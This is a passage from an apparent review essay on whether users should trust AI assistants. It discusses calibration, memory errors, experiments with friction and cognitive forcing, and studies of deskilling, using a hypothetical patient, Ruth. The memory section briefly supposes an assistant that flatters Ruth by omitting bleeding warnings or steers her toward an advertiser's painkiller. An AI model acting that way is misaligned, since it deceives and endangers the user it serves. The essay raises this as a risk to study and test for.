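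Software that compares answers in the background could at least catch this kind of inconsistency. Artificial Analysis includes such a test in another index, which checks whether a model's decision stays consistent when testers reorder or reword the options or negate the question. If an assistant says yes when Ruth asks whether the painkiller is safe, it should not also say yes when she asks whether it is dangerous.

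### What Ruth thinks the assistant knows

A calibrated model can still leave its user miscalibrated. Suppose the painkiller answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model's internal probabilities reflect this, but the model writes the answer in the same even tone as everything else. Ruth takes it as nearly certain because the wording leaves out the uncertainty she needed to know about.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues measured this loss by comparing people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence. People's confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

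The researchers then matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, the calibration gap substantially, although people generally remained less well calibrated than the models. This is encouraging because it means part of the problem lies in how an assistant phrases its answers, which developers can change without building a better model.

Hedged wording helps only if the model's confidence is reliable, and Karnatak and colleagues' warning about stated confidence applies here too. Users also have to notice the hedge. Someone who has stopped questioning her assistant may read "this is probably safe, though I'm not certain" as "safe". Hedging therefore suits people who are still somewhat attentive, while for others the assistant has to decline to answer.

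Manzini and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like behaviour can make up for low reliability in winning people's trust. If so, giving an assistant a warmer voice may raise users' confidence without making it more accurate. Stating a numerical confidence for every answer isn't an attractive alternative. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday, which is calibrated but absurd.

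### Remembering Ruth

The answer to Ruth's question about her dose depends more on what the assistant has saved about her than on what the model learned in training. An assistant's memory is usually stored outside the language model. Software saves short notes or whole conversations, and when the user asks something, it finds the ones that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Many assistants let users view the saved notes, delete them, or correct them by saying that something has changed.

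Otto's notebook does much less than the assistant, so less can go wrong with it, and when he crosses out an address, he can see that he has done it. When Ruth records her dose, the assistant may shorten "five milligrams until your next blood test" to "five milligrams daily". Later, the search may miss the note or find an older one, or the model may misstate the right one. If Ruth reports a new dose, the software may save it without deleting the old one, and then the answer she gets depends on which note the search finds.

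A perfect memory would remove these faults but not a more persistent one, which is that the record itself may be wrong. If Ruth misheard her doctor and recorded five milligrams instead of four, an excellent assistant will tell her five every evening for years, however she asks. It will pass every test of consistency. It may even be well calibrated in one sense, since it can be 99.9% sure that the record says five, but that doesn't make the record any more likely to be true. A worse assistant that sometimes gave a different figure might have prompted her to ring the surgery.

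Records can also become false without anyone making a mistake. Doctors adjust the dose of some blood thinners, such as warfarin, after regular blood tests, so a note that was right in March may be wrong in June. Kalai and colleagues describe a related limit of their theory. Some errors can't be judged from the question and answer alone, such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. Whether "five milligrams" is the right answer for Ruth depends on an appointment the assistant may not know about.

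The assistant's own answers create a further risk if they enter its memory. Suppose that in March it tells Ruth she can take the painkiller, and she replies "good, remember that". In June it finds the note and tells her that, according to her records, she can take it. The generated answer now looks like a stored fact. It even meets the fourth trust-and-glue condition, past endorsement, because Ruth consciously accepted it and had the assistant keep it. But her endorsement offers her little protection, because the answer she endorsed came from the assistant.

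Memory may also make an assistant more agreeable. The more it has stored about what Ruth believes and dislikes hearing, the more a model disposed to flatter her has to work with. If the assistant has noted that she finds warnings about bleeding alarmist, it could use that to explain the risk better, or it could leave the warning out. Measuring calibration on strangers' questions doesn't show which will happen, so developers would have to test the same questions with and without a user's stored history.

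Accuracy is only part of what an assistant needs to deserve trust. Manzini and colleagues argue that trust is justified only if there is evidence that both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned, meaning that their interests, values and incentives fit with the user's. An assistant could be right about every drug interaction and still steer Ruth towards an advertiser's painkiller, and remembering her worries would make it better able to do so.

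Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding maintainability to the trust-and-glue list because of such changes. Maintainability means that people remain able to judge whether a tool still deserves its place in their thinking. Without it, Oliveira argues, they would control the tool's place only when they adopted it. The condition matters more for an assistant than for a notebook, because an assistant's stored notes and the model that reads them can both change.

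Ruth might meet this condition by occasionally reviewing the assistant's notes with her pharmacist, but neither of them can review what it will use if the notes are long or if it draws on hundreds of old conversations instead of a short list. A developer who wanted to meet Oliveira's condition would keep medical facts in a separate list that fits on one screen.

### Which answers Ruth could leave unquestioned

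A good design for handling the dose is feasible and depends little on the model. The assistant would store the doctor's instruction word for word, with its date and source, and show it unaltered. It would replace the old dose when a new one arrived, and never save its own advice as the doctor's. It could also apply abstention to memory. If the calendar shows a blood test since the last recorded dose, the assistant should tell Ruth that it may not have her current one. Ruth could then reasonably treat the record much as Otto treats his notebook, though the record would still be wrong if she had misheard the dose.

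Relying on the assistant's answer about the painkiller requires a different kind of evidence. If testers asked the assistant 300 questions about drug interactions and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1 in 100. They would need about 30,000 answers without an error to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Ruth could never gather that much evidence from her own use, and a developer who replaced the model would have to run the tests again. A company could run such tests for a narrow subject, such as common painkillers and blood thinners, but no one could write test questions in advance for everything else people ask a general assistant.

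## Whether friction improves people's judgment

Where nobody has tested an assistant's answers in advance, a wrong one will get through unless Ruth catches it. Friction is supposed to help her do that, and researchers have run experiments to find out whether it does. Most of the designs they have tried do one of four things:

- Ask for the user's own answer first. Ruth would say whether she thought the painkiller was safe before the assistant did.
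- Delay or withhold output. The answer appears after a wait or an extra click, or the assistant gives its reasoning and leaves out the conclusion.
- Mark doubtful passages. The assistant highlights the words it is least sure of, or adds a reminder to check.
- Pose questions or objections. It might ask Ruth what she is assuming about her other medicines.

Friction that makes people think before they accept advice is called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid settling on their first diagnosis.

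Friction could reduce overreliance by making people reject more of an assistant's advice, whether right or wrong, so an experiment on judgment has to measure underreliance too. Some studies instead measure what people remember or how involved they felt.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment that many later studies build on. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions. The researchers had it misread a quarter of the photographs, so they knew when it was wrong.

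Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation and, in one version, a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three remaining designs used cognitive forcing, which required people to choose an answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. Each of the 199 participants tried two designs. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

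| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled people's success and reduced how often they chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Over all the questions, though, forcing made no significant difference. People caught more of the AI's mistakes but lost some of the benefit of its good advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people succeeded about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. These figures are rough because the published averages are adjusted for differences between participants.

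The three forcing designs did about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for people's own answers over making them wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but, on average, liked and trusted them only slightly less. However, the more someone liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

### Refusing good advice

A larger trial, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), used a real language model, GPT-4o. The researchers asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice and answered again. The researchers supplied right and wrong LSAT advice equally often.

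One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth got an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it. These are the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
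| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Both also seem to have reduced how often people followed right advice, although those drops were small enough to be due to chance. The reminder was the only design that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. None of the three significantly changed how many questions people finally got right.

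The reminder's advantage did not carry over to the jars, where leaving out the last step of the calculation had the clearest effect. If any move towards the advice counts as using it, people's use of harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but their use of helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing.

Even the participants who saw ordinary advice had first answered for themselves, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding more friction, and it may understate friction's effect on people who go straight to the assistant. It also used only two LSAT questions, so the reminder's success could easily depend on which questions the researchers chose.

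Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they chose well. Among the individual designs, this pattern was significant only for highlighting. That is a bad sign for showing people where a model is unsure, which is meant to make them less confident in its mistakes.

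### How often the assistant is wrong

Experimenters plant many more errors than a good assistant would make, because they need enough errors to study. This makes friction look more useful than it would be in everyday use.

Highlighting cut the rate at which people followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points and the rate for right advice by 14. If those figures are accurate and Ruth gets 100 answers that contradict what she thinks, 50 of them wrong, highlighting would stop her from following 9 wrong answers and 7 right ones. If only 10 are wrong, it would stop her from following about 2 wrong answers and about 13 right ones.

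Friction could be worthwhile in the second case only if following a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for questions about blood thinners, but is unlikely for questions about train times.

The calculation has weaknesses. The 14-point drop may be partly chance, and people who knew that an assistant was usually right might not reject so much of its advice. The assistant's overall error rate is also not quite the right figure to use, because an assistant is more likely to be wrong when it contradicts the user than when it agrees with her. The results of the meal experiment are more favorable to friction. By the same rough method, forcing there would help as much as it hurt if the AI were wrong about one time in five.

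Friction that makes people more cautious about everything does more harm as assistants improve, unless it also helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Designers can respond by adding friction only in some cases.

### An extra click for people who know the subject

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues tested one way of choosing those cases. They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was sometimes wrong.

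In the friction group, participants first took a quiz with five questions on each subject. During the main test, they could press a button to see the model's answer. If they had beaten the model's expected score in that subject, a second button appeared, with a comparison of their performance and the model's and a question about whether they really wanted to see its answer.

People in this group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues find this encouraging because people did more of the work themselves, seemingly without becoming less accurate.

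But the researchers counted requests for answers, not wrong answers accepted. They didn't record what participants thought before looking, and some said they had clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. Fewer clicks could therefore mean less overreliance or just less checking.

The friction group also asked for help less often in biology, even though nobody did well enough on the biology quiz to get the second button there. They had not outscored the model in biology, so they had less reason to avoid its help. They may have heard that the model was weak at mathematics and assumed it was weak in general. The friction group did rate the model's accuracy lower in every subject, and they tended to be more confident in themselves.

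Five questions are also too few to identify an expert, because someone who knows half the answers in a subject has a nearly one in five chance of getting at least four right.

Adding an extra click only for people with expertise makes sense if the aim is to keep capable people in practice. But they are the people best able to do without the assistant, and the click wouldn't protect Ruth, who would do badly on a quiz about drug interactions and so would go straight to the answer. If she needs friction at all, it is where the assistant is likely to be wrong.

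### Questions and objections

Sarkar, who wants AI to challenge its users, has since helped test two ways of doing so. In Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers had planted errors in three of the tasks. One group took short quizzes on what the steps of each plan assumed. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

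The assumptions quiz led people to accept significantly fewer flawed drafts than the what-if exercise did. But neither kind of friction differed significantly from no friction, so the result doesn't show that challenging people is better than leaving them alone.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes this harder to interpret. The quiz group had the highest raw accuracy, but in the adjusted analysis the quiz more than halved the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with no friction. The adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the raw ranking. People also did better on the flawed drafts in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the raw figures. One plausible explanation is that mistakes were coded as successes in the adjusted analysis. If so, the quiz significantly improved accuracy compared with no friction, but if the analysis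 is correct as published, the quiz reduced it.

People's ratings were a poor guide to how well the exercises worked. They rated the two together as more helpful than either alone, but they were not significantly better at catching errors when they did both than when they did just one.

Questions did worse in a study of fact-checking. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged 40 claims and could request advice in one of eight styles. One claim was that Phil Knight created ASICS. Plain advice gives the evidence that Knight co-founded Nike, while a Socratic adviser asks how Nike and ASICS are connected.

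Plain evidence and step-by-step explanations of the reasoning both improved people's accuracy. Socratic questions took people about 18 seconds longer than plain evidence and did not significantly improve their accuracy. This is unsurprising, because someone who has never heard of two companies learns nothing from being asked how they are connected.

Some deliberately bad advice also helped. One style mixed true information with absurdities, such as saying that noble gases are generous and maintain a "high-class stature", and people's accuracy rose significantly after reading it. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that spotting the nonsense may have made people examine the claim more carefully. They also give a simpler explanation: 26 of the 40 claims were false, so anything that made people more suspicious would have raised their scores. Each style also had its own five claims, so some of the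 differences between styles may come from the claims themselves. People's confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't improve accuracy.

### Telling people why

Sabouri and colleagues conclude from these results that friction should be "legible", meaning that people should understand why an assistant is asking them to pause and what they can do next. This sounds sensible, because Ruth may think her assistant is broken if it makes her wait without explanation. If she knows it stopped her because two sources conflict about the painkiller, she knows what to ask the pharmacist.

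But the study did not test this. The researchers represented each style with a numbered picture of an animal and told participants nothing about the styles beforehand, so they could not compare people who had received an explanation with people who hadn't. A proper test would give two groups the same friction and explain it to only one of them.

The LSAT trial's reminder that the model "may not have complete information about your context" comes closest to friction with an explanation. It was also the most successful design on the LSAT questions. This is consistent with the idea that friction works better when it is explained, but the reminder was also the quickest design to read, and it did not work as well on the jar task.

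### Feeling involved

Some friction is meant to keep people involved in their work, whether or not it makes them better at catching errors. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six awkward ones:

- One required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user had written.
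- One asked for the user's tentative answer before replying.
- One blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once.
- One showed its reply for only 15 seconds at a time.
- One wrote a single sentence per turn.
- One replied only with questions.

All six awkward versions of the chatbot made the work harder and slower, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. With the ordinary chatbot, people rated their sense of ownership at 2 out of 5 on average. The awkward versions raised this by 1 to 2.25 points, and the questions-only chatbot raised it the most.

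The effects on memory were less consistent. Later in the same session, people recalled more of what they had written with five of the six designs, all except the one that asked for their own answer first. Chen and Gero suggest this is because people contributed an idea but then received finished prose from the chatbot that they could adopt without much thought. Only the single-sentence and questions-only chatbots made people significantly better at picking out a sentence they had written from altered versions of it.

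Writing without a chatbot was faster on average than using any of the six designs. It also produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot. The study suggests that people who want to remember a short paragraph they write should write it without a chatbot. Friction might have more of an advantage in a longer task that requires research.

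The study doesn't show whether friction improves judgment, because it did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers. Remembering a paragraph for part of an hour also doesn't show that they learned anything lasting. The study does show how readily people get around friction without thinking more. One participant padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back in.

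### Who puts up with it

People also differ in how they respond to being slowed down. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas. The designers used it normally, then with every second word missing, then with the words appearing slowly, and finally with each idea expressed as a cryptic metaphor.

Four of the six designers made use of at least some of the friction. They picked keywords out of the broken text, came up with their own ideas while waiting, or treated the metaphors as puzzles. One said the vague output was "like jelly", because it let her move more freely. The other two mostly found the friction annoying. One of them had copied the AI's ideas word for word when the tool worked normally, the habit that friction is supposed to break.

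Kocaballi and colleagues warn that the people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it. With six participants, this is only a hypothesis. The study also did not measure whether the designers' judgment improved. Everyone encountered the frictions in the same order, so the one designer who gave up at the metaphors may have done so because of the metaphors themselves or because they came last.

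The pattern was different in the meal experiment, which had many more participants. Buçinca and colleagues divided people into halves by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves identify the right ingredient to remove, raising success from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed thinking more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only the first group also got significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

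Forcing designs may widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't, though the difference between the two halves of the participants was modest. Unexpectedly, the people who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, while the others rated the two about the same. This is compatible with the researchers' suggestion of stricter friction for people who are less inclined to think hard, since those people did not seem to mind the forcing designs in this experiment.

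### Rare and targeted friction

Friction that works in an experiment can still fail in a product, because users may stop noticing it, become annoyed or switch to an easier assistant. In the fact-checking study, the style of advice people liked most did not significantly improve their accuracy. A company that followed its users' preferences could easily remove the features that helped them.

Several of Chen and Gero's participants asked for a chatbot that could switch between questioning them and helping them directly. Making friction optional would reduce the annoyance, but the people who turned the questions on would often be those who already wanted to think for themselves. The designer who copied the AI's ideas would presumably leave the questions off.

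Habituation is harder to assess because the experiments were short. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder, as they do with repeated false alarms. Half their participants finished in under ten minutes. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and even the longest sessions in these studies lasted about an hour. Ruth might see the same reminder every evening for years, so its success with people who saw it a few times is weak evidence that it would help her.

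The usual reply is to make friction rare. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective kinds only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to substantially improve the final decision. This is similar to calibrated friction. People would have fewer interruptions to resent or get used to, and each one would be more likely to concern a real error.

The LSAT figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the targeting would have to be. If following a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, highlighting does more good than harm only when at least 44% of the highlighted answers are wrong. The hypothetical trigger described earlier, which flagged 8 wrong answers and 9 right ones, would just meet that threshold. If following a wrong answer did seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, only about one in ten highlighted answers would need to be wrong.

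This is the best case for friction, but it is mostly untested. The extra-click experiment came closest to testing it, and its effects spread to questions that had no extra click. An occasional warning could likewise make people more doubtful of everything the assistant says, or less careful whenever it gives no warning. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months as they used an assistant that made mistakes about as often as real ones do, and count how many switched to something easier.

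## Whether easy reliance weakens skill and independent thought

Friction might be worth having even if it rarely caught an error, because it could keep people in practice. The worry about seamless assistants here is deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. Researchers have measured four different effects under this heading, and people often cite evidence of one as if it were evidence of another:

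- Losing a skill. A doctor who used to find growths in the bowel unaided now misses more of them.
- Never acquiring a skill. A programmer finishes a job with unfamiliar software but doesn't learn how the software works.
- Giving up sooner. Someone who can still add fractions skips the difficult ones.
- Thinking less while the tool is present. A student asks for an essay instead of working out what to say.

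People use labour-saving tools so that they can think about something else, so thinking less about a task is not in itself a harm. The tendency to give up sooner may wear off within an hour. Both matter mainly because they reduce practice, and people who practise less could eventually lose the skill.

To show that an assistant caused any of these effects, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The surest way is to decide at random who gets the assistant. If people choose for themselves, those who rely on it most may already have been the least able or least interested.

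### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The control group did all 15 alone. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants did the last three problems alone.

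Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and wrong answers weren't penalized, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The second trial repeated the first with 667 people and a short test at the start. The third gave 201 people reading comprehension questions. They answered five with or without the AI, then three without it. Each trial took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

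| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in solving are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call small to moderate. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except for skipping in the second trial.

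The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. The second trial screened people before they had any help, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That trial also gave the control group a sidebar that disappeared, in case the change of screen itself put people off.

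Giving up explains only part of the drop. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in each trial the difference in skipping between the groups is about half the difference in solving. Even if the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, it would still have done worse.

A simpler explanation than forgetting is that the control group had just practised on a dozen problems while many people in the AI group had copied answers. People are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do alone. Their trials didn't test either idea. They also tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would fade within hours or build up over months of daily use.

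In the second trial, the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. Because participants chose how to use the AI, this comparison can't show that hints caused the better results. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, while the control group solved 77% under nearly the same conditions. The groups therefore probably already differed in ability or effort, even though they had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

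### Finishing the job without learning it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 experienced programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The gap was largest for debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while they worked and had to resolve them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

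Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as much as the group without AI. Four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code, were the slowest and averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods. Still, the last result is a useful warning to anyone who designs for scrutiny, because those four people checked their code often but left the thinking to the assistant.

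A larger trial found the opposite overall effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use ordinary chatbots scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. The chatbot group also broke the rules of the first test more often, and excluding students who admitted doing so cuts the immediate gain roughly in half. Nobody appears to have broken the rules in the second session. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

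Participants' goals may explain why the trials' results differ. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay, and both groups spent about the same time studying. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The programmers were told to finish as fast as they could, and the people solving fractions gained nothing by learning. Chatbots seem to help people who want to learn, and to let those who only want to finish a task do so without learning.

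How the students used AI fits this explanation. The 9% of AI users who had it do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on their first essay, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. They had also spent about a third less time reading and searching than students who used AI as a tutor.

### Doctors with and without the software

None of these trials shows people losing a skill built up over years. Evidence on that comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors performed without such software after four Polish centres had introduced it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

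*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports on 19 experienced doctors who began using AI software during colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. If using the software caused the drop, patients examined without it got worse care because their doctors had used it on other patients.

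The study can't show that the software caused the drop. Nobody assigned the software at random, and according to the review, the patients, the season or some other trend could have changed between the two periods. Most of the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but unrecorded differences may also have mattered.

A Norwegian study followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 doctors' work before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three periods. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was almost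 the same as at the start once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period. But its result for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. One possible explanation for the difference is that the software never helped Norway's experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it. Another is that the Polish doctors were moving between colonoscopies with and without the software, while the Norwegians had to get used to working without it altogether. We can't tell from either study which explanation is right.

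A little evidence suggests that trainees can even learn from software that points out growths during a colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with the software went on to do better colonoscopies without it than doctors who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. Each growth the software points out gives the doctor another example to look at, which may be why it damages skill less than a chatbot that gives a finished answer.

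### Habits of thought

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and heavier users reported less reflection on their own understanding, less interest in why things work and less critical thinking. The link between use and reflection was the strongest, with a standardised coefficient of −0.66, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Long experience with AI didn't seem to protect students.

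These associations are large, but they come from a single survey based entirely on students' self-reports. Students who dislike reflecting may be more likely to turn to AI. The statistical model assumes that trust affects use and that use affects thinking, but the researchers chose those directions from theory, and their data could not show whether the effects actually run the other way. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they can report only associations.

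### Spotting false news

An assistant that encourages scrutiny relies on its users' ability to tell true claims from false ones. If using AI weakened that ability, scrutiny would become less effective as people used assistants more. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*.

In each of three sessions, 67 people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was in recognising fakes.

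Another of the study's results suggests that this was not a skill wearing away. When people judged items at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, the decline was only 6.8 points, which could be chance. The problem seems to have arisen mostly within sessions. Participants may have stopped looking hard because the chatbot had been doing it for them, or they may have been tired after up to nine rounds of discussion about each of four items.

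Rani and colleagues had no control group, as they acknowledge, so people who did the same task without a chatbot might have got worse too. The study is good evidence that a chatbot that argues for the right answer doesn't teach people to find it, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot damages their judgment in the long run.

Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned. Over the four weeks, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to trusting it. One of them said at first that it hadn't taught them anything, and at the end that it had taught them to check several sources. The group as a whole showed no such improvement.

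### The calculator reply

A defender of seamless assistants can accept all of this and still question whether the loss of skill matters. Many adults would struggle to do long division on paper, but few suffer for it, because a calculator is always at hand and practically never wrong. If an assistant were as dependable, people wouldn't need the skills they lost by relying on it. Rani's participants were much better at spotting fakes with the chatbot than they had ever been alone.

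The reply depends on the assistant being available as well as accurate. If the software fails halfway through a colonoscopy, the doctor still has to examine the patient. The reply also depends on the person having already learned whatever else the skill supports. Liu and colleagues point out that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though fractions may seem like a job for a calculator.

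Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, argue that comparing language models to calculators is misleading for some kinds of work. When a tool retrieves facts or carries out a fixed procedure, the user gives up one limited skill, often for good reason. But a language model can also do what they call integrative reasoning, which includes combining information, building an argument and evaluating it. Someone who hands over this reasoning may lose the independence of mind needed to govern the tool.

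Ruth's questions divide fairly neatly along this line. Her dose is a fact to retrieve. Checking a painkiller against a list of interactions is a procedure she never knew how to do. Deciding whether to have the knee operation takes integrative reasoning. If she always left such decisions to the assistant, she might get worse at making them, and its accuracy wouldn't make up for that, because the right choice depends partly on her.

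Used as a general rule, though, the distinction makes handing over facts look safer than it is, because people reason with what they know. Klein and Klein describe brain-imaging studies in which an area that detects conflict became more active even when people gave the tempting wrong answer, as if part of the brain had registered a problem. They argue that people who know little about a subject can't act on such a signal, because they have nothing to compare the answer with. The studies used reasoning puzzles, so applying them to chatbots is a hypothesis. But if it is right, a fact that people remember can make them doubt a chatbot's answer in a way that a fact they would have to look up can't. If Faiza had relied on her phone for the fact that the deep sea is dark, she would have had no reason to look it up when a chatbot told her that creatures there live on sunlight.

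It may be more useful to ask whether a person needs the knowledge to notice a serious mistake. People mostly don't need long division for this, but they do need a rough sense of how large the result should be. Ruth needs to know the strength of her tablets, but not the list of interactions.

### Losing the means of noticing

The intermediate position, epistemic integration, is the most exposed to this problem because it requires users to know enough to notice when an assistant becomes unreliable. If relying on the assistant weakens that knowledge, a user could meet this requirement in her first year and fail it in her fifth, with no change in the assistant and no sign that her own knowledge had declined. Debugging code and recognising fakes, the two skills that suffered most in these studies, both involve noticing that something is wrong.

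Naeem and Hauser's advice to give expert systems to experts depends on the experts keeping their skills. The Norwegian results suggest they can, at least for a few months. Shen and Tamkin's results are more worrying, because a profession also needs newcomers. A programmer who learned to debug before assistants existed can catch an assistant's mistakes, but someone who learns with one from the start may never learn to.

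Friction alone doesn't solve this, because people can check an answer only if they still know enough to do so. Designers also have to protect that knowledge. They could have people learn the basics before getting full access, or do some of the work unaided from time to time. Pilots and surgeons might accept that, but Ruth has little to gain from it, since she isn't training to be a pharmacist and quizzing her won't repair her memory. An assistant would therefore need to determine whether its user wants to learn something or only to get it done, and that may change within a day.

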